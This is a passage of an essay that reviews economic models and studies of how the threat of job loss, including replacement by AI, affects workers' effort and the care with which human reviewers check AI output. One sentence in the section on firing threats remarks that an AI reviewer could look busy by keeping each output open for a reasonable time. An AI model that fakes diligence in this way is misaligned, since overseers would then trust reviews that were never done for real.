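A reviewer's effort can also change when someone else on the team is likely to be replaced. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a project on which people work one after another. Each person can see whether the one just before them did their part. The company sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays people only if it does. Each person's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, so the company can set payments at which people work if the person before them worked and shirk otherwise. Anyone who shirks then causes everyone after them to shirk too, which gives people a strong reason to work.

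An AI that always does its part breaks the chain in which one worker's shirking leads the next to shirk. Suppose there are three workers, effort costs each of them c, and the chance of success halves for each one who shirks. If the first worker shirks, the other two follow, and the chance of success drops from 1 to 1/8. The first worker therefore needs a payment for success of at least c/(1 − 1/8), or about 1.14c, to be willing to work. The second needs 1.33c and the third 2c, because fewer people follow when a later worker shirks.

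Suppose the company announces a 50 percent chance that an AI will replace the third worker. If the first worker shirks and the AI does replace the third, only two parts go undone and the chance of success is 1/4. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of success after the first worker shirks is 3/16, so that worker's required payment rises to 1.23c. The second worker's rises from 1.33c to 1.60c. If the company keeps the old payments, both workers prefer to shirk.

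In this example, the two workers have less reason to work because their carelessness does less damage, not because they fear losing their jobs, which aren't at risk. Something similar could happen in AI review when a rater checks an answer, a senior reviewer checks the rater, and a manager signs off. If software may soon take over the sign-off, the rater and the senior reviewer may need more pay to stay careful. The model fits this arrangement only if their pay depends on the final result and they can see whether the step before theirs was done properly. It doesn't fit raters who work alone for an hourly wage.

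The effect is strong enough to change the company's best plan. Cheng and colleagues find that, in a team of three, the company should never replace the middle worker, who connects the other two, and should sometimes leave AI capacity unused. The incentive problem disappears if the company can program the AI to shirk whenever the previous worker has shirked, because the AI then no longer breaks the chain. They assume that workers can't tell whether a person or an AI did the previous step. If everyone can see where the AI is, the company can no longer gain from keeping workers uncertain.

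### Competing with the AI

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, describe a situation in which the prospect of replacement can encourage effort. Their main principle is that a company minimizing its costs replaces a person when

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C is the cost of using the person, R is the risk that the person brings, and C′ and R′ are the same quantities for the AI. The weight λ reflects how much the company cares about risk. An AI that is cheaper to run can therefore still lose to a human reviewer if its mistakes could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity.

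They then let both sides improve before the company decides. The person can learn new skills, redesign the work or try harder, and the AI's side can invest in making it more capable or reliable. The person's chance of being chosen, P, follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two risk-adjusted costs. The gain from a little more effort is proportional to

P(1 − P)

The incentive to put in effort is proportional to the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing. This product is 0.25 when the contest is even, 0.09 when the person has a 10 percent chance of winning, and about 0.01 when the chance is 1 percent. With everything else equal, a reviewer with a 1 percent or 99 percent chance of winning has about one twenty-fifth of the incentive of a reviewer in an even contest.

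This implies that effort should rise as an AI catches up with its reviewers and fall once it pulls ahead. That pattern follows from the curve Banerjee and Singh chose, and they don't test it on data. Competing with the AI, in their sense, can include spending an evening learning to manage AI systems, which may not make a reviewer any better at reading the next day's queue and may leave them more tired. Where the AI's errors have become rare, incentive collapse also weakens the reward for checking, even if the reviewer and the AI are closely matched in competing for the job.

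The two models disagree about replacement because they make different assumptions about who controls it. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the company sets the chance of replacement in advance, so working harder can't save a worker's job, whereas in Banerjee and Singh's model, the worker's effort affects the decision. A moderator who has heard that the vendor contract ends in June is closer to the first situation, even if the moderator and the classifier are equally good.

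Falling behind a machine may also discourage people in a way that neither model includes. In *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) analyzed two experiments with 60 people each. Participants worked beside a robotic arm, counting the letter G in strings of text for a chance to win up to $3.90 in each round. Each correct count raised a participant's chance of winning by one percentage point. Each string the robot got right lowered that chance by one point in one experiment and raised it by one point in the other.

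An extra string was always worth the same to the participant, so someone who cared only about average winnings should have ignored the robot. But in the experiment where the robot's success hurt them, participants scored about 0.04 points less for each additional point the robot scored. In the experiment where its success helped them, the estimated effect was slightly positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the experiments was statistically significant. Dreyfuss and colleagues attribute this difference to disappointment, arguing that people who already expect to lose have less of it to avoid by working.

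A robot that did ten points better would lower human output by less than half a point, which is a tiny effect. But participants also barely responded to the size of the prize, so the robot's effect might be larger in work where people respond more to money. Participants also liked the robot less and rated their own competence lower when its good performance cost them money.

### References, pride, severance and the next job

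In the basic model of Shapiro and Stiglitz, a worker whose job disappears ends up in the same position as one fired for shirking. Real employers often treat the two differently, which can restore much of the lost incentive to work hard.

Severance pay is the simplest example. If replaced workers receive a payment G and fired workers receive nothing, the required wage falls by bG. With b = 4, a payment of about 0.49e, or roughly half a year's effort cost, brings the amount by which the required wage exceeds rV back from 3.025e to 1.075e. A reviewer who is fired now loses the severance payment, which matters more as the end of the job approaches. But the reviewer has to believe the employer will pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that when a worker forfeits money for shirking, the firm has a reason to claim that the worker shirked, and outsiders can't easily check.

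A bad reference works similarly. If being fired for careless work does lasting career damage worth D, the required wage falls by (r + b)D. With D at half a year's effort cost and b = 4, the required wage above rV drops to e, which only compensates for the effort. The reviewer then has a reason to be careful even if the current job has no future. Shapiro and Stiglitz exclude this effect by treating all workers as identical, so that being fired carries no stigma, but they accept that concern for reputation may discipline workers. They suggest that their results matter most in lower-paid work, where employers look less at employment histories. By that reasoning, a doctor who signs off on AI drafts has more reason to stay careful to the end than a rater whom the company knows only by an account number.

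Professional pride makes effort less of a burden. If careful work gives a reviewer satisfaction worth half of e, every required wage in the first table is halved. A reviewer who would rather do the job properly than skim it needs no threat. This satisfaction is fixed in the models, so they don't show whether it would last once the reviewer learns that the employer wants to replace them with software.

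The prospect of a next job can raise or lower effort. A reviewer with three months left may want to spend working hours on applications, so attending to the queue means giving up more, which raises e. But if AI is replacing reviewers everywhere, a fired reviewer will take longer to find work, and V falls. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that when all employers are alike, the required wage depends on the sum of b and a, where a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. Suppose b rises from 0.1 to 1 across an occupation while the usual job search lengthens from three months to a year, so a falls from 4 to 1. The required wage, measured above unemployment benefits, then falls from 3.075e to 2.025e. A reviewer in a shrinking occupation could therefore work harder to keep a job that won't last, while one whose employer is automating alone could stop trying and look elsewhere.

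## What uncertainty about keeping a job does to careful work

The reviewers in those models decide how carefully to read by weighing pay against effort, but real people who fear for their jobs may read worse without deciding to. Psychologists have studied job insecurity for decades, mostly with questionnaires and in workplaces with no AI to review. Some of their theories predict that insecurity makes people work better, and others that it makes them work worse.

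Worry can take up attention that the work needs. People who want to look productive may cut corners on whatever the employer doesn't count. Others may withdraw because they feel the employer has broken an unspoken promise that people who do good work will keep their jobs. Sverke and colleagues describe this promise as part of a "psychological contract".

People who fear losing their jobs may work harder so that their employer keeps them. In interviews for *Employees Perceptions of Job Insecurity and Performance*, a human resources manager who feared a change of bosses described wanting to "make as few errors as possible". A lawyer became stricter about schedules and tried to work faster. Both made more effort, but only the manager was clearly trying to be more careful.

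### The average effect is small

Sverke and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 106 studies, with 119 separate samples and 50,928 people in 33 countries. It covered only insecurity about losing the job itself, the kind that the threat of being replaced involves. The table gives the average correlations between job insecurity and five kinds of performance.

| Kind of performance | Examples | Correlation with job insecurity |
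|---|---|---|
| Task | Carrying out the main duties of the job | −0.14 |
| Contextual | Helping colleagues, improving how the organization works | −0.14 |
| Safety | Following safety rules | −0.16 |
| Counterproductive | Lateness, negligence, theft | +0.11 |
| Creativity | Coming up with new ideas and using them | −0.10 |

The result for creativity, which came from only ten studies, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other four results were, and in each of them insecure workers did worse.

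These relationships are weak. The correlation between job insecurity and task performance is −0.14, and squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, so differences in insecurity account for about 2 percent of the differences in performance. If both follow bell curves, the more insecure of two randomly chosen workers will be the worse performer about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if insecurity made no difference. Correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires strengthens the correlation only to −0.17.

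Job insecurity had a correlation of −0.15 with task performance when workers rated their own performance and −0.09 when their supervisors rated it. The second figure accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance. The self-rated figure may overstate the link, because someone in a gloomy mood may give gloomy answers about both job prospects and performance even if their work hasn't suffered. But supervisors don't see everything either, and Sverke and colleagues cite research in which supervisors' ratings agreed only weakly with workers' own.

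The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because people who perform badly have good reason to feel insecure. Studies that measure insecurity first and performance later help with this problem, and in them the average correlation between insecurity and task performance was not distinguishable from zero. Sverke and colleagues suggest that insecurity may harm task performance only briefly, since people have to do their main duties to keep the job. Earlier insecurity was still correlated with counterproductive behavior, at 0.16, but only three studies tested this.

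Results also vary widely between studies, so in some workplaces insecure workers may perform as well as secure ones, or even better. Sverke and colleagues looked for an explanation in national welfare systems. The correlation between insecurity and task performance was −0.04 in Scandinavia, −0.12 in English-speaking countries and −0.20 in Southern Europe, as one would expect if generous benefits make job loss less frightening. But it was −0.18 in countries with German-style social insurance, which also protect workers well.

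For safety, the pattern was reversed. The correlation was −0.20 in Scandinavia and only −0.05 in Southern Europe, perhaps because people who are used to secure jobs react more strongly when they feel insecure. Checking AI output is a reviewer's main task, but it also resembles following safety rules, because it slows the work and usually has no visible benefit. We therefore can't tell from the national comparisons where insecure reviewers would do worst.

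### Worry and attention

In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) surveyed 176 American workers online. They asked the workers how much people at their workplace worried about losing valued parts of their jobs, how much pressure there was to produce, and how often they themselves had lapses of memory or attention, such as accidentally throwing away an important document. A month later, they asked about injuries.

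Workers in more insecure workplaces reported more lapses, and workers who reported more lapses also reported more injuries. Pressure to produce was more strongly linked to lapses where insecurity was high. If the same is true of AI review, a company that lengthens reviewers' queues while planning to automate their department could lose more accuracy than it would from either change alone.

Lapses like these could also make a reviewer miss a wrong figure. But Lee and colleagues asked about insecurity and lapses in the same survey, so the month's delay doesn't help show which came first. The respondents also reported everything themselves and might not notice their own lapses. We can't tell from any of this how much a reviewer's hit rate would fall.

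### Cutting corners to look productive

In 1999, the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues surveyed 237 workers at two poultry-processing plants, according to ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001). One plant had laid off a whole shift amid rumors that it would close. The other was replacing its swing shift with a night shift and expected to lose workers who could not work at night, such as single parents without childcare. The workers who worried most about losing their jobs were less motivated to follow safety rules, followed them less and had more wrist, arm and hand injuries. They cut corners to meet production quotas, believing that managers wanted this and would try to keep them on.

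According to *Job insecurity can have an impact on worker safety* (2001), the workers answered questions just after the announcements and again six months later. Both plants expected to produce as much as before, and many workers told Probst that they were taking shortcuts to keep production up. Heavier workloads could therefore explain some of the shortcuts. The data on rule-breaking and injuries also came from the workers themselves.

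Probst then tested the effect of layoffs in a laboratory experiment published in 2002. According to the summary in *Safety and Insecurity* (Probst, 2004), participants threatened with layoffs focused more on production, but broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than participants with secure jobs. Because the experimenter created the threat, poor work can't have caused it. For AI review, this would mean that insecure reviewers check at least as many outputs as before, but check each one less carefully. An employer who looked only at the number of outputs reviewed might think that the threat had improved the reviewers' work.

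Insecurity doesn't always have this effect. Parker, Axtell and Turner followed 161 employees of a glass manufacturer and found, contrary to their prediction, that those with less secure jobs worked more safely. Probst points out that the company was running safety campaigns and new training at the time, so employees might have expected it to consider safety when choosing whom to lay off. At the poultry plants, safety had no clear role in layoff decisions. Probst argues that insecure workers look for clues about what will keep them employed, and do more of it.

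Probst tested this idea with a survey of 136 production workers at a manufacturer in the Pacific Northwest. On average, they rated the importance to their company of meeting production schedules at 4.33 out of 5, and of employee safety and health at 3.66. Among workers who thought the company cared little about safety, the more insecure ones knew less about safety, broke more rules, and had more accidents and near misses. These links were weaker among workers who thought the company took safety seriously. This was a single survey of workers' own reports, so it can't prove that the company's attitude made the difference.

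If the explanation is right, reviewers with insecure jobs will skim if their employer ranks them by speed and read closely if it checks for missed errors, as long as they think their performance can save their jobs.

### Harder work, but of what kind?

*Productivity, counterproductive and creativity* (Probst, Stewart and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with a task close to AI review. According to Washington State Magazine, 104 students, whose average age was about 30, worked as copy editors for a mock newspaper and received lottery tickets for good work. Halfway through, some got an urgent memo saying that half of them would lose their jobs, depending on performance. Those who lost their jobs would have to return their tickets and fill out paperwork for the rest of the session.

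The threat raised productivity but made the students worse at a creative problem. They had to use a box of tacks to attach a lighted candle to a wall without dripping wax on the floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Of the students under threat, 55 percent failed to find this solution, compared with 35 percent of the control group. If the groups were about the same size, that difference is barely statistically significant.

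Copy editing is a form of error detection, so the rise in productivity suggests that a threat to their jobs could make reviewers work harder. But a copy editor can be more productive by correcting more mistakes or by getting through more text, and a reviewer who got through more text might well miss more errors. The candle problem tests the ability to see a familiar object in a new way, which may help a reviewer notice an unfamiliar kind of AI error. Nobody told the students that their jobs depended on solving the problem, though, so they may have saved their effort for the editing.

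Probst and colleagues also surveyed 144 employees of five organizations. The insecure employees were less creative but reported fewer counterproductive behaviors, the reverse of the average in the meta-analysis. They may have behaved better to protect their jobs, or been less willing to admit misbehavior.

*Firing Threats and Tenure* (Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and Rassenti, 2013) reports a large effect on output in another experiment, which used small organizations created for the study, each with one boss and nine employees. Over five 20-minute periods, employees could add up tables of 36 numbers, browse the internet or chat, and the boss could watch them. Some organizations paid only a fixed wage. Others paid the same wage but let the boss fire one employee after each of the second, third and fourth periods. A third group paid the fixed wage plus everything employees earned from the tables.

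Organizations whose bosses could fire people produced more than twice as much as those that only paid a fixed wage, even though they had lost about 30 percent of their people to firings by the end. Wrong answers reduced the total, so the gain did not come from rushing. Employees who could lose their jobs also spent far less time on the internet and in the chat room.

Organizations that paid employees for each table produced 32.6 percent more than those that relied on the threat of firing. Employees in the two groups spent similar shares of their time browsing the internet, 8.7 and 7.5 percent, so the difference came from how much they produced while working. Corgnet and colleagues conclude that employees under threat sometimes stayed at their workstations to look hardworking. The higher pay may also have helped employees paid per table concentrate better. An AI reviewer could look busy in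 the same way by keeping each output open for a reasonable length of time.

In the last period, the boss could no longer fire anyone, and output in the threatened group fell to about the level of the organizations that paid only a fixed wage. This fits the no-shirking condition. A reviewer who is certain to lose the job in June is in a similar position to those employees, except that severance pay or a reference may still depend on good work.

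In the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, the threat of a robot had no detectable effect on output, but participants were already paid for what they produced. Reviewers on hourly wages are more like the employees under threat of firing, who earned nothing extra for their output.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people work harder when losing a job would hurt more. The economists Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton found that less productive workers put in more effort when local unemployment rose (reported in Pechter, 2013, *Does threat of layoffs make workers work harder?*). This supports the earlier prediction that a reviewer in a shrinking occupation might try harder to keep the job.

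### Teachers who could not save their jobs by working harder

An AI system usually threatens a whole job, not just the people who do it badly. *Sometimes It's Personal* distinguishes threats to the person from threats to the job. The firings and layoffs in the two experiments above were threats to the person, which people could reduce by performing better. During the Great Recession, schoolteachers in the United States faced a threat that they could not reduce that way.

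In *Are There Hidden Costs Associated with Conducting Layoffs?*, Strunk, Goldhaber and colleagues (2018) studied teachers in Los Angeles and Washington State from 2007–08 to 2012–13. School districts had to plan layoffs before they knew their budgets, so they warned many more teachers than they let go. Over four years, Los Angeles sent 14,142 warning notices and laid off 4,445 teachers, about half of whom returned the following year. Washington's districts sent 3,538 notices and laid off 561. California law required districts to lay off teachers by seniority within each teaching area, and more than 95 percent of Washington's districts had agreed to do the same. A teacher with a notice therefore had little or no chance of keeping the job by teaching better.

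The researchers measured each teacher's effectiveness by "value added", the difference between students' actual math and English scores and the scores predicted from their earlier scores and backgrounds. They then compared each teacher's value added in different years. The effects below are in student standard deviations, so −0.06 means the average student scored 6 percent of a standard deviation lower.

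| Experience of the layoff process | Los Angeles | Washington State |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, but the district withdrew the notice | No detectable effect (3,625 teachers) | −0.05 in the same year (279 teachers) |
| Laid off, then rehired | −0.06 in the next year (634 teachers) | Too few to tell (17 teachers) |

The loss in Los Angeles was about as large as the difference between having a first-year teacher and one with three or four years' experience. Both that loss and the one in Washington were about a fifth of the standard deviation of teachers' measured effectiveness. In the second year after the layoff, the estimated loss in Los Angeles was smaller, at 0.03 to 0.04, and not always statistically significant.

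The timing of the tests could have hidden an effect of withdrawn notices in Los Angeles. California districts had to send notices by March 15, in the middle of the testing period. By then, teachers had already done most of the teaching that the tests measured. If a teacher spent April looking for another job instead of planning lessons, that year's scores would not show it. The district had to tell teachers by May 15 whether it was withdrawing their notices, so the threat was over before the next school year began. Washington districts often posted their lists in March, and many did so in January or February, which left more time for the threat to affect teaching before the tests.

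Washington provides the better evidence on the effect of threat alone, because the teachers studied there never lost their jobs. The teachers whom Los Angeles laid off and rehired did lose theirs, and some of them probably spent the summer looking for work when they would normally have prepared for the next year. But Washington's result comes from fewer teachers and is less secure. Strunk and colleagues calculated that it would no longer be statistically significant if 33 percent of the estimated effect were due to bias, compared with 61 percent for Los Angeles.

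In Los Angeles, the researchers also had enough data to check the years before a layoff, and they found no decline in the teachers' results. This makes it less likely that the layoffs coincided with a problem that had already begun. Rehired teachers tended to get classes with lower previous scores, but the effect remained when the researchers took this into account, and also when they allowed for moves to a new school or grade. They conclude that the likely causes were lower commitment, lower morale and time spent looking for other work.

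These results suggest that skilled people did worse work under a threat they could not influence, which is a warning for AI review. Teachers, like reviewers, do much of their work without anyone checking how carefully they do it. But teaching involves much more than checking, and we can't tell from test scores whether the affected teachers became distracted, prepared less or stopped caring.

### Fear of AI and job performance

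Research on fear of AI relies heavily on questionnaires. A common "AI awareness" scale has four items, including "I think my job could be replaced by AI." Newer scales distinguish people who see AI as a hindrance to their careers from those who see it as a challenge and expect to learn from it.

Li and Sun (2026), in *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance*, surveyed 369 manufacturing employees in three waves. People who saw AI as a challenge scored higher on adaptive performance, which is how well they adjust to changes at work, while those who saw it as a hindrance scored lower. Li and Sun attribute part of the difference to job crafting, which means reshaping one's own tasks and working relationships. On this account, one reviewer could respond to an announcement about automation by learning new skills, while another could respond to the same announcement by withdrawing.

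The survey is weak evidence about careful checking, because someone can adapt well to new software and still miss its errors. It also relies on employees' self-reports, and spreading the questions over three waves does not fix that. Some of the correlation may come from the wording. The challenge scale includes the statement that job uncertainty from AI "will help me to learn a lot", and anyone who agrees with that probably thinks of themselves as adaptable.

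Earlier studies differ on how people respond when they see AI as a threat. Li and Sun cite research that links AI awareness to depression, cynicism, thoughts of quitting and knowledge hiding. But they also cite a study that found no significant relationship between seeing AI as a hindrance and job crafting, and another in which service employees felt more pressure to perform and responded by reshaping their jobs.

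Studies of factory robots are somewhat closer to replacement threat. In *The Impact of Job Insecurity on Organisational Citizenship Behaviour and Task Performance*, operators on robotized furniture production lines who felt more insecure about their jobs had lower task performance and did less to help the organization beyond their duties. *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, by Yam, Tang and colleagues, examines the effects of introducing robots at work. According to the University of Georgia's *Are robots wrecking the workplace?*, the introduction of engineering robots at a manufacturer made employees more insecure, more burned out and more likely to snap at one another. In a separate experiment, reading articles about advances in robots was enough to make people worry more about their jobs. Researchers could use such articles to create replacement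 threat in a laboratory, but the University of Georgia account doesn't cover whether the worried readers worked less carefully.

Objective measures of checking could produce different results from the questionnaires. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, for example, participants who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors. If fear of replacement makes reviewers dislike AI, it could therefore make them more vigilant.

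This finding warrants caution. More than half of the participants never filled in the attitude survey, and the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so people who disliked AI may have differed in other ways. Disliking AI is also different from fearing it. A reviewer may fear a system because it seems good enough to do the job, and may therefore trust it too much.

### The missing experiment

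No published experiment appears to have measured how many of an AI's errors reviewers catch after being told that it might replace them. Each of the closest experiments lacks an important part of that test.

| Experiment | Threat to participants' jobs | Work | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrales and colleagues | Replacement by a robot | Counting letters and adding numbers | Output |
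| Probst and colleagues | Layoff of half the group | Copy editing | Productivity and problem solving |
| Beck and colleagues | None | Checking figures attributed to an AI | Missed errors and false alarms |
| Wiles and colleagues | None, though some drafts supposedly came from an "AI employee" | Reviewing documents | Errors caught and share of flags that were right |

The robot experiment tested the threat closest to the relevant one, but it may have been too small to detect a modest effect, because only 60 of its 900 participants were in the control group. The meta-analysis's average correlation of −0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations between threatened and unthreatened groups of equal size. Even with all the threatened participants combined, the experiment had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a gap that small. Its null result is therefore compatible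 with the meta-analysis's average effect.

A direct test would tell a randomly chosen group of reviewers that the system may take over their work, and give all reviewers the same queue with a known set of errors. It would need about 200 reviewers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 standard deviations, or about 480 in each group if the true effect is closer to the supervisor-rated correlation of −0.09. The queue would also need enough wrong and correct outputs to measure each reviewer's sensitivity and threshold reliably. The studies of physicians who checked AI drafts and heart-sound classifications had only 20 and 48 participants, and studies of that size would probably fail to detect the effect if it exists.

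Making the threat believable would be harder than recruiting enough people. Online volunteers have no job for the AI to take, and losing a second round of paid tasks is a poor substitute for losing a salary. Employees have more to lose, but falsely telling them that their jobs are at risk could harm them. An employer that already planned to automate could instead tell randomly chosen teams at different times, and compare how many known errors were caught by teams that had heard the news and teams that had not.

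## What happens after closures, layoffs and labour disputes

Bergman and Wigblad (1999), in *Workers' Last Performance*, examined four workplaces under open or hidden threat of closure and found surprising gains in productivity. Researchers call this rise the closedown effect. The no-shirking condition implies the opposite, that people who know their jobs are ending will put in less effort as the last day approaches. Bergman and Wigblad attributed the gains to managers losing interest in keeping the old order at the plant and workers becoming more involved in how production was run, rather than to fear or anything else managers had actively done.

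If reviewers responded the same way, telling them an AI will take over might do little harm to their checking. But sales at a German bakery chain fell sharply when staff learned their shops would close, and an American tire plant made dangerous tires during a bitter labor dispute. One possible reason for the difference is that people work worse when they think their employer has treated someone unfairly.

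### Higher output before the last day

The business economist Magnus Hansson studied ten closures at manufacturing companies between 2002 and 2007, eight of them in Sweden. According to the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), productivity in every case dropped when the company announced the closure, while people were angry, sad and worried, then rose once negotiations had ended and everyone knew the terms.

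Hansson's explanation is that people eventually know what will happen to them, and that managers supervise them less closely. With managers busy elsewhere, workers can reorganize their own jobs, and people with no formal authority start to lead. At one plant described in Hansson's dissertation, *On closedowns*, conflicts became rarer and ended sooner. A personnel program helped at first but mattered less as the closure went on. Hansson contrasts this with ordinary downsizing, which he says leaves employees uncertain and in conflict and hampers production.

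Less supervision may not be essential, though. In *Goal setting and plant closure*, Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011) studied a 29-month closure in which managers kept setting high targets for productivity and efficiency. They surveyed 151 employees in February 2006 and again a year later, and concluded that the targets worked. They argue that people gradually accepted the closure and made new career plans, so that finishing the old job properly became a step towards the next one.

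Hansson describes a mood of unfairness in closing plants even as output increased, so feeling well treated does not explain the rise in productivity. In a second set of closures, where managers gave workers little support, the increase was still statistically significant in three cases out of four. The thesis *Organizational death and employee motivation* reports that during a plant closure, low performers who thought they were being treated unjustly worked harder, perhaps for the sake of their self-respect, while high performers stopped performing. If reviewers behaved like this, average effort could rise while the team lost the careful work of the people best able to spot difficult errors.

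These studies have serious limits as evidence about careful work. Bergman and Wigblad ask in their subtitle why "some factories" do their best work during the countdown, and cases studied because output rose don't show how often it rises. Hansson's figures come from the factories' own production statistics. A plant that is due to close can also stop training people and trying out new products, which would raise output per hour even if nobody worked harder. Most importantly, a count of finished goods doesn't show how many were faulty.

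### Four weeks' notice at a bakery chain

Friebel and colleagues had better data for separating the effect of an announcement from other influences. They studied a chain of 193 small shops with about 1,400 sales assistants, most of them women working part-time. Pay and promotion prospects were modest, but the company rarely laid anyone off. After the discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl began selling cheap fresh bread, the parent company told the chain to get rid of its weaker shops. Managers drew up a secret list of 57 shops in the spring of 2014, then sold 43 and closed the other 14 by the end of the year.

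Staff learned what would happen to their own shop only four weeks beforehand, and different shops got the news in different months. *The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2016) therefore compares shops that had heard with shops that had not, adjusting for each shop's past sales and for the season.

*Downsizing Announcements, Job Security Perceptions, and Worksite Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the study, estimates that sales fell by an average of 26 percent after a closure announcement and 7 percent after a sale announcement. The 2016 version estimated 21 and 6 percent. The exact size of the fall after closure announcements is uncertain because there were only 14 closures. The standard error in the 2016 version implies a plausible range of about 11 to 31 percent.

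A sale was much less threatening than a closure. The new owner had to honor existing contracts, and the team stayed together. When a shop closed, the company offered most of the staff other jobs, but the team broke up and many people left instead.

Sales fell more where staff had felt secure before the announcement. In the 2016 version, the fall was also larger in shops with a higher share of permanent employees, although those employees faced a lower risk of unemployment than temporary ones. Shops with a share about 20 percentage points above average lost roughly an extra 10 percent of sales after a closure announcement. Friebel and colleagues conclude that staff put in less effort because the company had broken the psychological contract.

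Incentives could produce the same pattern. Permanent employees had a stronger incentive than temporary ones to protect their jobs, so they lost more of that incentive when the jobs were about to end. Before the announcements, the researchers had also asked employees how inclined they were to return good or bad treatment in kind. Shops with higher scores did not clearly lose more sales, which fits poorly with the explanation that staff were retaliating against the company.

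The shops lost this much business within a few weeks, although opening hours, staffing plans, prices and products stayed the same. For shops that the company sold, Friebel and colleagues also had customer counts up to September 2014. Sales in those months fell by 4.7 percent and the number of customers by 3.7 percent, while spending per customer barely changed. The researchers think that staff served people more slowly, so queues grew at busy times, but customer numbers would also have fallen if regular customers had heard the news and gone elsewhere. District managers also complained that more people were failing to turn up for work, but the company supplied no attendance records. Only two closures fell within those months, too few for a similar breakdown.

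The difference in notice could explain much of the contrast with the factories. Hansson also saw productivity drop after the announcement and recover only when people knew the terms. Four weeks may have been long enough for productivity to drop at the bakeries but too short for it to recover. Longer notice also allows employers and workers to plan together. *The Quest for CSR in Closedowns* describes four Swedish closures, chosen as examples of good practice, in which managers and employees had long notice and coordinated what they did. Factory workers who escape close supervision can also rearrange production, while a sales assistant still has to serve the next customer.

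A moderator or rater whose contract ends next month is more like the bakery staff in both respects, while a hospital doctor who learns that an AI will take over part of their job in two years is more like the factory workers.

### Watching colleagues lose their jobs

People facing a closure may work less out of resentment, but also for practical reasons, such as looking for another job. Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, tried to isolate the effect of resentment. They set up a call center in Germany and hired 195 people to carry out a telephone survey about refugees and volunteering. Each person was to work two shifts of three and a half hours, a week apart, for 40 euros per shift, which was a third above the minimum wage. The researchers paid workers on arrival and told them repeatedly that there would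 be no further work. Workers on the second shift therefore could not lose money or a future job by working slowly.

Before the second shift, the researchers told one group only that the project had enough workers. A second group also learned that the project would have 20 percent fewer staff, but the only explanation they got was "organizational reasons." The third group read that the employer had laid off some of their colleagues to reduce costs and had picked them at random. The researchers did dismiss people from the second and third groups, but later paid them the promised wage for answering a survey.

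All groups did less work in the second shift. In the first two groups, the number of calls fell by about 8 percent and time on the phone by about 16 percent. In the group that knew about the layoffs, calls fell by 19 percent and phone time by 29 percent. After statistical adjustments, Heinz and colleagues estimated that the layoff message reduced both measures by about 12 percent. Since wages did not change, each call cost the employer roughly 14 percent more than it would have without the message. Workers who had read about the layoffs made their first successful call about eight minutes later and their last about twelve minutes earlier.

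The quality of the callers' work may have suffered too, which is more relevant to reviewers. In the first shift, callers completed an interview with 17.4 percent of the people they reached. In the second, the rate was 15.3 percent among workers who knew about the layoffs and 20.4 percent among those who knew only that there were fewer staff. That gap is statistically significant, but more than half of it seems to come from an improvement in the comparison group. So the evidence that resentment made callers worse at persuading strangers is weaker than the evidence that it made them stop early.

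Heinz and colleagues used questionnaires after the experiment to check several explanations other than unfairness. Almost everyone had believed that there would be no further work. Workers who knew about the layoffs rated the managers as competent as the other groups did, saw the survey as about equally important, and were just as satisfied with how the managers had treated them personally. But they rated the managers' treatment of colleagues lower, at 8.7 out of 10, compared with 9.3 in each of the other groups.

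A difference of 0.6 points is small, and in a simple comparison it was not quite statistically significant. Group averages also can't show whether the people who were most upset were the ones who reduced their effort. The researchers therefore asked 43 human resources managers to predict the results. The managers expected an average of 74.5 calls in the layoff group, and the actual average was 75.3. After learning the results, 77 percent of them picked unfairness from five possible reasons. Their predictions were accurate, but their choice of a reason is still an opinion. The published version, *Measuring the indirect effects of adverse employer behaviour on worker productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2020), more cautiously describes the evidence for unfairness as "suggestive."

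An earlier laboratory experiment supports the idea that people respond to who made the decision. As Friebel and colleagues recount, Drzensky and Heinz let some participants who played employers dismiss a randomly chosen group member for extra money. The remaining members cut their effort by 43 percent when an employer dismissed someone, but worked as hard as before when the experimenters made the dismissal.

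A company that replaces some of its reviewers with an AI to save money has made that decision itself. But it would rarely choose whom to dismiss at random, which is part of what offended people in the call center. Heinz and colleagues asked 212 students to rate the fairness of different layoffs from 1 to 10. Random layoffs at a healthy company scored 2.7, whether or not the company gave cost savings as the reason. Random layoffs scored 4.3 if the company's survival was at stake. Layoffs scored 5.0 if a healthy company mostly dismissed its least productive workers to save costs. None of the scenarios involved handing the work to a machine.

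Offshoring may be a better comparison, because there too the work continues but lower-paid workers do it. In *Downsizing Effects on Survivors* (2010), a survey of 13,683 employees in the United States, those who had kept their jobs through offshoring thought their employer was less fair, and felt less attached to it, than employees who had seen no downsizing did. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether their work got worse.

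### Dangerous tires from Decatur

All these studies counted sales, calls or finished goods. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) provides evidence about hidden defects from a workplace where people actually worked alongside their replacements. In August 2000, Bridgestone/Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tires because the tread could suddenly separate from the steel belts at speed. Regulators linked the tires under investigation to 271 deaths. Many of the worst tires came from a plant in Decatur, Illinois.

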